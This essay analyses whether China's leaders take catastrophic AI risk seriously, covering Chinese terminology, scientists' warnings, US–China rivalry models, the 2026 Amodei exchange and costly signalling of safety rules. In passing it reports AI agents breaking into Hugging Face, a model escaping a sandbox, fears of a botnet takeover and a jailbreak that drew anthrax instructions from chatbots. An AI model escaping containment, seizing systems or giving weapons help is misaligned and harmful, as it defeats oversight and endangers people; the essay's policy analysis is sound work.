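The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for seat belt, food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*), the last of which is in the name of Chen's ministry. It also appears in *zhengzhi anquan*, political security, which means above all the protection of Party rule. A Chinese speaker can usually tell from the neighbouring words which meaning is intended, but "AI *anquan*" could mean either.

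Chinese leaders have said for years that the country must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can mean safety or security, so a safety engineer could take this as an instruction to build models that do what their operators intend and stop when told to, while a censor could think it means models that never help anyone organise a protest. "Controllable" is just as ambiguous, because the one in control could be the operator, the Party, or China as a country that does not want to depend on American chips. Sheehan thinks the context long pointed to national security and sovereign control.

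The meaning of *anquan* (safety or security) shifts quickly in the Chinese wording of Xi's July speech, reported in am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026). The word occurs five times in the short passage on risk. The first two uses concern AI that people might misuse or fail to control. In the last three, Xi objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, a complaint plainly aimed at the United States. The official English text uses "secure and controllable" in this passage but "safe, secure and controllable" later.

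The surrounding text can settle some cases. A clause probably concerns accidents if it follows mentions of biosecurity and disaster relief, and unrest if it follows mentions of political rumours. Xi's phrase about human control is harder to explain as a demand for censorship, since a chatbot that criticises the Party is still under somebody's control. But the two fears overlap, because an AI system that escaped human control would also have escaped the Party's, as Sheehan and Singer remark.

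### What Chinese scientists have said

Some of China's leading computer scientists have described the danger more bluntly than any politician. In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, both of Peking University, wrote a paper with five colleagues on the risks of AGI. They argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, would be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

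Gao has had unusual access to China's leaders: he sits on several of the government's scientific advisory bodies and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. But he gave that lecture three years before the paper, so it does not show that he warned the leadership about catastrophe. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture at the 2025 session. In July 2024 Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, which is a reason to postpone precautions.

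Huang's advice has also been mixed. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views from 2015, when he hoped machines would surpass the human brain and be less narrow-minded. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. He expects AGI around 2045. The institute he chairs, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has done little safety research of its own.

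Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spoken with more urgency. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning of mass deaths and even human extinction. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Yao, Xue, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of Huang's institute, signed a statement in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

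Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, but the published letter was about teaching and research and does not show that Xi had read Yao's warnings.

Xue Lan's committee offers better evidence that experts can influence official language. He chaired the science ministry's advisory body on AI governance, which in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to be "always under human control". Two years later, almost the same words appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan explains that academics in China often have more say in policy than their American counterparts, because they fill the advisory bodies and business leaders are less willing to speak out. It is less certain that the argument behind the phrase also reached China's leaders, because hardly any politician would object to human control.

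*Logogram* suggests that Chinese scientists avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable room to speak where the Party has not settled its position, as with AGI. Most of the talks the paper cites were in Chinese, for audiences in China, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. Some speakers may just want to look farsighted. Zhou Bowen, however, has acted on his argument that safety should advance as fast as capability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, does some of the country's best work on dangerous capability evaluations.

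### Three ways to read Beijing

The Carnegie researchers think official concern is moving towards catastrophic risk. Their best evidence is how the framework changed between 2024 and 2025, and who it is meant for. Sheehan and Singer judge that it mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released the revision during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to national standards on labelling AI-generated content. The researchers still find that Beijing gives development more weight than risk.

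Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warns against assuming that "safety" means the same thing in China as in the West. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety that resembled Western ones. The China Media Project found that ten of them also helped write the standard for registering chatbots. That standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, partly created by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

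Colville also points to national ambition. The government's 2017 plan for AI gave a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth, according to the China Media Project. An expert commentary on the 2025 framework said it would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Using a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked, Colville also got DeepSeek and Qwen chatbots to produce instructions for making anthrax. He asks why such a heavily regulated industry has not fixed such a basic problem.

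The chatbot tests are evidence of how well companies protect their models, and perhaps of what regulators check, but they are weak evidence of whether Xi fears a pandemic. Colville also thought a reversal on open source was impossible, because Xi had promised to deepen cooperation on it. That looks too strong given the export controls proposed in October 2026, although the draft exempted open release.

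Much of what Carnegie and the China Media Project say is compatible. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven China's binding rules on AI and will probably remain the priority. A government can put censorship first and still become more worried about biological weapons. The two sources disagree mainly about what Beijing would do if protecting against catastrophe hindered growth or prestige. Colville's pessimism on that question seems well founded, but it applies less to a measure that would barely hinder either.

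In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, asks why governments that claim to fear for human survival go straight back to competing. She argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley seem indispensable, Europe's emphasis on ethics suits its strength in regulation, and China's phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance. She does not deny that the dangers are real, and still wants technical research and contingency plans.

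Chinese officials who share Dong's view will discount warnings from American companies, and Beijing's hostile response to Anthropic's call for a slowdown suggests that many do share it. *World Journal*, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Chen's essay shows that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared mission. But Dong's theory does not easily explain why Chinese drafters would put self-replicating AI into guidance meant for Chinese engineers, where there is no foreign rival to outmanoeuvre.

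CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards and state oversight can contain. This attitude fits parts of all three readings. Leaders who hold it are unlikely to accept a long pause, but they might well accept a safety test.

### What would settle the dispute

Xi would probably give speeches about safe and controllable AI whether or not he feared a catastrophe, so more of them would be very weak evidence of what he believes. Evidence is useful only if it is much more likely under one reading of his views than under the others.

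Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that the leadership takes catastrophic risk seriously. The chance of another speech on human control is 90 per cent if it does and 70 per cent if it doesn't, so hearing one should raise the observer's estimate only to 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). Suppose instead that Beijing requires companies to test for biological weapons skills even in models they never release. If the chance of that is 40 per cent for a worried leadership and 5 per cent for an unworried one, the estimate should rise from 50 to 89 per cent.

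Government-ordered tests of unreleased models would suggest that China's leaders see the danger, because a government concerned only with what the public reads has no reason to order them. Sheehan suggests watching for a new institution with the authority to test frontier models, and for laboratories' evaluations to become part of regulation. A decision to hold back a popular Chinese model because of the information it could give about pathogens would also be evidence, since China would lose users and influence that it wants. Guidance written for officials alone would be better evidence than anything released in English, but outsiders seldom see it.

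Another test is whether China's leaders worry about Chinese models as well as American ones such as Claude, as they would if they feared loss of control for its own sake and not mainly American power. In August 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a sandbox at Britain's AISI, *The Straits Times* reports. The two frontier models that Chen named a month later were both American.

### How much belief is enough

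China's leaders do not have to rank a catastrophe above subversion for a cheap measure to make sense, but they do have to give the scientists some credence. Let q be the probability an official gives to the scientists' being right about the danger. If they are wrong, suppose the risk is zero. With H, s, r, L and C as in the test for acting alone, except that H is now the chance of catastrophe if the scientists are right, the measure is worth adopting when:

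q > C ÷ (H × s × r × L)

If H is 5 per cent, the lower of the survey medians that Gan cites, and the earlier invented values stay at 25 per cent for s, 10 per cent for r and $20 trillion for L, a $100 million measure is worth adopting when q is above 0.4 per cent. An official who thought there was only one chance in 200 that Yao and Xue were right would still have reason to approve it.

The threshold for q rises quickly under worse assumptions. If Chinese systems cause only 5 per cent of the danger and the measure removes only 1 per cent of that, q has to exceed 20 per cent. It also has to exceed 20 per cent if the original values hold but the measure costs $5 billion. So for an expensive measure, it matters a great deal whether the leadership takes the scientists seriously or merely repeats their phrases.

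Most officials do not make such calculations, and a busy one may treat half a per cent as zero. What they support also depends on which danger they believe in. An official who has learned from Chen's essay to fear Mythos will want better defences for Chinese power stations and banks, but may see no reason to test Qwen for knowledge of pathogens.

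## Rivalry with the United States as a reason to hold back

Officials in Beijing could fully accept the scientists' warnings and still oppose a safety measure because they thought it would help the United States. They might fear that the measure would slow Chinese developers, reveal what Chinese models can do or strengthen the case for American controls on China. They might also want to hold it back as a concession they could offer later in exchange for something else.

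### Relative gains

States that fear each other care about their standing against a rival as well as their own benefit. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain more, because the rival could turn the difference into military power.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put the idea into a formula in 1988. If a state gains x from a deal, its rival gains y, and k measures how much the state minds the gap, the deal is worth this much to the state:

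x − k(y − x)

In the worked example from the test for acting alone, a safety measure brought China $10 billion in protection and other countries $50 billion. Suppose $15 billion of that $50 billion went to the United States. If k is 1, the measure is still worth $5 billion to China, even after counting its objection to protecting a rival for free. The measure becomes worthless to China only if k reaches 2.

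A state that cared only about its standing relative to a rival would not mind a catastrophe that hurt both countries equally. China's leaders are unlikely to think this way about a disaster that could kill them or end their rule. Their more serious worry is that a safety measure could make China lose ground in AI.

### Adding rivalry to the test

China gained by acting alone if H × s × r × L was greater than C, where the left side is the expected loss that the measure prevents and C is its cost. Rivalry adds a term to the cost:

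H × s × r × L > C + m × V

Here m is how much the measure lowers the chance that China leads in AI, and V is how much the leadership values leading.

In the example, the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would cost China $20 trillion, the benefit is $10 billion. If the leadership also values leading in AI at $20 trillion, lowering the chance of leading by the same amount cancels the whole benefit. An opponent of the measure would therefore only have to show a 1 in 2,000 chance that it would make China lose the race.

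Nobody can measure such a small change, so much depends on V. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading in AI means, including which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination. Leading would be worth a small fraction of $20 trillion if it only meant selling more software, but it could be worth as much as avoiding a catastrophe if coming second meant the end of Party rule.

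V could even exceed L. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They cite a warning that officials who thought this way about AI might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

Some Chinese scholars want China to aim for less than victory over the United States in AI. Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* presents the views of Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who thinks China should seek rough parity rather than try to crush its opponent. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di favours practical uses of AI over a quest for superintelligence and wants as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese systems. Neither speaks for the leadership, but a government that followed their advice would care less about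 reaching the most advanced AI first.

### Whether a measure would slow China down

A simple model can estimate how much lost time lowers China's chance of leading. Suppose the first country to reach some very advanced level of AI becomes the leader, and China is expected to get there seven months after the United States, the average lag Epoch AI found. If the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months (an invented figure), China has a 28 per cent chance of arriving first. Each day of lost research then lowers that chance by about 0.09 percentage points.

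The table shows how much delay would cancel the $10 billion benefit.

| Value placed on leading (V) | Fall in China's chance of leading | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | 0.05 points | About half a day |
| $5 trillion | 0.2 points | About two days |
| $1 trillion | 1 point | About 11 days |
| $200 billion | 5 points | About eight weeks |

The top row is a difficulty for the self-interest argument. A leadership that valued being first as highly as avoiding catastrophe would have reason to reject a measure that delayed its researchers by a single day. The delay it could accept grows in proportion to the harm the measure prevents, but one can't assume that a short delay is harmless.

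The best reply is that delaying a model's release need not delay research. A company can train its next model while testers examine the finished one, so it loses only the computing power and staff time the tests use. If tests took 0.1 per cent of a developer's computing power, and research slowed in proportion, the developer would lose about half a day over an 18-month race. At 1 per cent, it would lose five or six days, which would be acceptable if leading were worth $1 trillion but not if it were worth $5 trillion. The real losses would probably be smaller, because a developer can cut its least useful experiments first.

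Safety tests would also affect China's computing capacity far less than American decisions to sell it more or fewer chips could. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. If every Chinese developer used 1 per cent of its computing power for tests, China would still have 14.85 per cent of the world's capacity for everything else. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has already loosened its chip controls several times, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200.

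Incident reporting takes almost no research time. Protecting unreleased weights slows researchers a little, but also makes their work harder for foreigners to steal, so it might improve China's chance of leading. China would lose users by keeping weights private, but this would do less to slow its research.

A pause is much harder to justify. In the model, a one-month pause in research lowers China's chance of arriving first by 2.7 percentage points. Even if leading is worth only $1 trillion, the expected loss is $27 billion, so the pause would have to prevent nearly three times as much expected harm as the original measure. It could do so if tests have just shown that an AI model is dangerous, because the risk of continuing is then much higher than the 2 per cent in the example.

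### Whether tests would reveal too much

A test report describes what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. American intelligence agencies would like to know which Chinese company is closest to building a powerful hacking tool, and Washington could use that information to justify tighter controls. Every regulator or outside tester who receives a copy gives spies another chance to steal it.

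China can address much of this concern by keeping results confidential. A Chinese state laboratory could run the tests, and a developer could give regulators a summary that leaves out its training methods. Secrecy protects little for open-weight models, which foreign institutes already test. The concern is more serious for unreleased models, but Chinese regulators also know the least about them.

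Complete secrecy also has dangers. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rival states may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Two countries could then go to war, each believing it would probably win. China might therefore want the United States to know something about its capabilities, though it would prefer to choose what to reveal.

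### Chips and distillation

Chinese officials hear American warnings about AI from the same country that restricts China's supply of chips. In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could violate American export controls. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China" (translated in Bishop 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*). Researchers at a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security wrote that month of American "AI containment against China", so the charge was well established before the disputes of 2026.

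Anthropic is in an especially awkward position, because it both warns of catastrophe and campaigns for the controls. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had barred majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated, from using its models. In 2026 Anthropic urged the United States and its allies not "to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". This gives a Chinese official an obvious reason to suspect the company's warnings, though it doesn't make them false.

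The two governments also disagree about distillation. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT models. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. The ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry.

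### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September, a few days after the advisory on distillation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he said that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since the summer. His second was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

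Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
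- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The weapons ban would hardly affect who leads in AI. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to enforce, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.

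The essay also contained a plan for keeping China behind. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the size of the lead limited how far democratic countries could slow down. His plan would therefore work better if China stayed further behind.

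The state-run Global Times replied the next day in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions for containing China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it came from the newspaper. An editorial commits the Chinese government to much less than a statement by Xi would.

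The foreign and commerce ministries responded to the essay on Monday 14 September. Asked about it, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. NDTV Profit reports that the ministry also urged countries to develop AI in an open and inclusive way. The commerce ministry more bluntly called the essay "further proof" that the United States sought technological hegemony, as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

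Three Chinese researchers expanded on this in the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting he would need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that the technology will decide national security.

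The White House had not adopted Amodei's plan. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call, but Donald Trump told reporters on Sunday that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he called efforts to make his administration slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

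Trump's position gives Beijing a better reason to hold back from safety measures than Amodei's essay does. If the American president intends to win regardless of the danger, the United States is less likely to match Chinese restraint. His position also strengthens the fear that the winner would use its lead against the loser.

Beijing's replies were narrower than the headlines suggest.

| Proposal | Beijing's response |
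|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | Rejected as containment and a bid for hegemony |
| Slow frontier development | Resisted, with a call for open and inclusive development |
| Put evaluators inside companies | No objection in the published replies |
| Report incidents | No objection, and agreement to a hotline later that month |

The ministries said nothing about evaluators, and China might still reject them, especially American ones. But the ministries could easily have denounced safety tests as part of the plot and did not. Chen Yixin's essay, published the day after Amodei's, even called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

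### Whether talk of danger invites controls

The exchange supports a subtler objection. If Chinese leaders agree that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, Americans can quote them to argue that it is too dangerous for China to have. A dispute over chip sales then becomes one about human survival, which makes it harder for Beijing to object.

Rivalry with the United States is a good reason for China to be careful about which international statements it signs, but a weak reason not to test Chinese models. The United States introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, largely on military grounds, and did not need China to admit to catastrophic risk first. American officials could also use a refusal to test as evidence that Chinese companies were reckless. And China can describe a testing rule as part of emergency planning, without repeating anything Anthropic has said.

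The Chinese government also uses safety arguments to defend its own controls. Its commerce ministry gave safety reasons for the export curbs it proposed in October 2026. Beijing has therefore already accepted much of the safety language it is thought to fear.

### Whether to sell safety instead of giving it away

Another reason to wait is that the United States might offer concessions in return for Chinese precautions. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. A Chinese negotiator might make testing China's models conditional on being able to buy the restricted chips.

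If the 2 per cent risk in the worked example is spread evenly over ten years, the measure brings China about $1 billion a year in protection and costs $100 million a year. Holding it back for two years would therefore cost China about $1.8 billion. Access to better chips could easily be worth more than that, so bargaining would make sense if the United States were willing to trade.

There is little sign that the United States would offer chips in return for Chinese cooperation on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei does not make American policy, but he is among the people most eager for Chinese cooperation, and even he does not propose trading chips for it.

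A Chinese threat not to test is also hard to believe, because untested Chinese models endanger China as well as the United States. American negotiators can expect Beijing to test them eventually for its own sake. They have more reason to offer concessions for steps China would not take alone, such as admitting foreign inspectors or pausing its research. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. China could test its models at home and still have all these measures left to negotiate over.

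### Whether racing serves either country

Most published arguments for racing to AGI come from Americans. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the idea in *Against racing to AGI*, find that it depends on four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI before its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
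- The security of other countries depends on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign scores to the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, though only the order of the scores matters. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They think the danger of catastrophe lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. But 1 is still more than 0, so this change alone does not make restraint the better choice.

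Restraint pays only if it makes the rival less likely to race. Let u be the chance that the rival races if the country does, and v the chance that it races if the country holds back. Using the lower score for a mutual race, racing is worth 4 − 3u on average and restraint is worth 3 − 3v. Restraint is better when:

u − v > 1/3

The scores are only a ranking, so the exact fraction means little. But Chinese restraint would have to change American behaviour a good deal, and Trump's remarks give little reason to expect that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race.

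They also note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race scored below 0, a country should hold back even if it were sure that the other would race. Whether L is larger than V depends on whether a catastrophe would be worse for the Party than American dominance.

Several of Rendall and colleagues' arguments make a mutual race look worse. If a race doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Even if AI did what its makers intended, a dictator could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its use. At most one country can win, they argue, and the loser will have helped to create the danger. They also worry about a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

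Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete dominance. AI might improve in many small steps, none of which gives the leader control over a rival one step behind. An advantage might require a lead of 15 steps, and a rival could prevent this by distilling the leader's models, stealing their weights or sabotaging its data centres. If they are right, V is smaller than people who favour racing believe, and China has less to fear from a short delay.

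The best argument for racing is that the leader can use its lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues discuss the version that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then give up part of it to make superintelligence safe, while using its strength to negotiate international rules. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

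A Chinese strategist can draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. If a longer American lead gives Washington more leverage, China has a reason to narrow that lead before the two countries negotiate. Fear of a settlement dictated by the United States would be reason enough to race, even if China does not want world domination. This is probably the best argument for China to race, because it holds even if China does not finish first.

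Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do this, and they point out that a rival might start a war before the leader finished. The Chinese version of the argument depends on American leaders becoming more willing to compromise as China catches up, but this might instead frighten them into going faster.

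The case against racing also rests on the unproven assumption that each country can still persuade the other not to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that the race has not clearly begun. They find little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China's proposed export curbs weaken this evidence slightly, though they largely spare open-weight models. In any case, a government that was racing might hide it.

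China can test its models whether or not it intends to race the United States. Testing sets China back only if it takes time from research or if a bad result forces the developer to stop.

A model described by The New Indian Express suggests that the results could also affect the race. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute studied a case in which the leading country pauses and the one behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips. Chinese leaders may discount a warning from Anthropic, but would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese laboratory's finding that a Chinese AI model had tried to escape its operators.

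## Whether rules at home would make China's offers abroad credible

Kodama's second reason for stricter Chinese rules is that they would make China's frequent calls for cooperation on AI safety easier to believe. American officials can dismiss these calls as propaganda or as an attempt to hold back the country in the lead. If Chinese developers had to obey binding rules on dangerous capabilities, the United States might be more willing to negotiate. China might then gain some protection from American models, which its own regulators cannot control.

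### Why outsiders learn little from a cheap measure

The political scientist James Fearon studied how a state can convince a rival of its intentions when it has a motive to lie. Promises are weak evidence, because a state that planned to break them would make them too. An act is better evidence if it is a costly signal, meaning that it is worth the expense to a sincere state but not to an insincere one. Mobilising troops in a crisis is one of his examples, since a bluffing government might not want to bear the expense.

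Suppose a safety measure costs C. A government that fears an AI catastrophe expects protection worth B from the measure, while one that doesn't fear a catastrophe expects none. Either government would gain W if Washington took the measure as proof of good faith. The worried government adopts the measure if B + W is greater than C, and the unworried one adopts it if W alone is greater than C. Outsiders can tell them apart only if:

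W < C < B + W

In the worked example, B was $10 billion and C was $100 million. If W were $2 billion (an invented figure), both governments would adopt the measure, so Washington would learn nothing from its adoption. Adoption would be informative only if the measure cost between $2 billion and $12 billion. The low cost therefore weakens Kodama's second argument, although it helps his first.

The problem is smaller if China expects little reward abroad. If that reward, W, were only $50 million, an unworried government would not spend $100 million to get it. American officials should therefore learn more from a rule Beijing adopts quietly for its own purposes than from one Xi announces at a summit.

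Washington also wants to know whether China would keep an agreement, which is a separate question from whether it fears a catastrophe. A government could be terrified of an engineered pandemic and still plan to overtake the United States while American companies slowed down. That government would gain more from being believed than an honest one. If being believed (W) were worth $2 billion to the honest government and $20 billion to the cheat, the cheat would pay more than the honest government for any signal that had to be paid for in advance.

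### What carries over from the American case

Patell and Guest (2026) study the same difficulty from the American side in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Without that reassurance, a frightened rival might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining the advantage.

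They distinguish four types of cost by when a state incurs them and whether incurring them depends on its later behaviour. The last column of the table adds a possible Chinese equivalent.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Possible Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a national testing centre |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Testing every new frontier model |
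| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public rule that Beijing would be embarrassed to waive |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Chips held in another country as a guarantee |

Patell and Guest find that sunk and installment costs are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state would accept them, wait until it had the advantage and then use that advantage. The same reasoning applies to a China that hoped to overtake a slower United States. A testing centre would show that the Chinese government could test models, but not that it would stop developing one.

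Tying hands is more promising because only a state that breaks its word suffers a penalty. But the penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about its reputation. This is the "power shift problem." It is less serious while China is behind, since China still needs foreign customers and chips, but it would become much more serious if China took the lead.

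The paper also describes a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change after it makes a promise. Xi is 73, and his successor might want something different. Xi could also change his mind if a Chinese company suddenly came close to building the world's best model.

A promise binds a leader only if somebody can punish the leader for breaking it. Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders would generally be punished more for backing down, because voters can remove them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that elites in many autocracies can also punish a leader. Neither threat looks strong for a technical rule on Chinese AI models, since few people in China would notice if regulators quietly waived it. Patell and Guest have similar doubts about the United States, where voters might not mind if a president broke a promise to a foreign adversary.

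Their example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them. China is a poor candidate for this because it already has too few chips. Some Chinese companies rent chips abroad, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November. Access to foreign chips can't guarantee China's good behaviour if Washington withdraws it for other reasons.

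These difficulties are greatest when a rival is sure that the other state will gain a decisive advantage and misuse it. If the rival is uncertain, several weak signals together may change its decision. This is encouraging for China, because Washington would need far less trust to compare testing methods than to agree to a pause.

A signal can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules for AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close. Similarly, a sudden Chinese rule on models that copy themselves might make American intelligence officers suspect that a Chinese laboratory had built one.

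### Making a cheap rule more convincing

China could choose rules that outsiders can check. If it required developers to remove knowledge of biological weapons from open-weight models, a foreign institute could download the next Qwen or DeepSeek model and test whether Alibaba or DeepSeek had complied. These tests would let the US government see whether China enforced the rule, without adding to the rule's cost.

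Models that a company keeps private are much harder to check. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to be confident that the known systems lacked a dangerous ability and that no secret systems existed. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country. China would probably consider that far more expensive than any safety test.

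A certificate from a Chinese regulator would not by itself make China's offers credible. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an online post about how AI treaties might fail, examines a proposal for independent national regulators that could shut down training runs and dissolve companies. It objects that regulatory independence "isn't really an aspiration" in China's political system. American officials would reasonably ask whether a regulator under the Party's control would report a failure that embarrassed the Party. But Party control could also make enforcement quick once the leadership wanted it, as happened with the illegal CFCs.

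Publishing test results would help if developers had to commit to publishing before they knew the results, because a company that publishes only its good results reveals little about its other models. A full report might help attackers, but a regulator could publish only the names of the tests and whether the model passed. The results would be more convincing if another laboratory could repeat the tests.

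A penalty on one of China's leading companies would hurt China more, and so would be better evidence. If regulators blocked a new DeepSeek model because it could help someone make a pathogen, China would lose users and prestige. But outsiders would still need to know why the regulators had acted. The Party has punished technology companies before, including Ant Group, because they had become too powerful. Another penalty for that reason would only confirm that the Party controls its companies.

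If-then commitments are the best way to ask little of developers now and still produce convincing evidence of China's sincerity later. Adopting a frontier safety policy takes little effort, so adoption alone proves little, but outsiders can then watch what happens when a model crosses a published threshold. If the state keeps a Chinese model off the market for that reason, the sacrifice will be strong evidence of Beijing's sincerity. If regulators raise the threshold just before the model arrives, Washington will have reason to doubt it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows that this is a real possibility.

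China can reasonably adopt a safety rule at home today because the rule is cheap, but it will make its offers abroad credible by keeping the rule after it becomes expensive. The argument for cheap measures doesn't cover that later expense.

### What the diplomacy has produced

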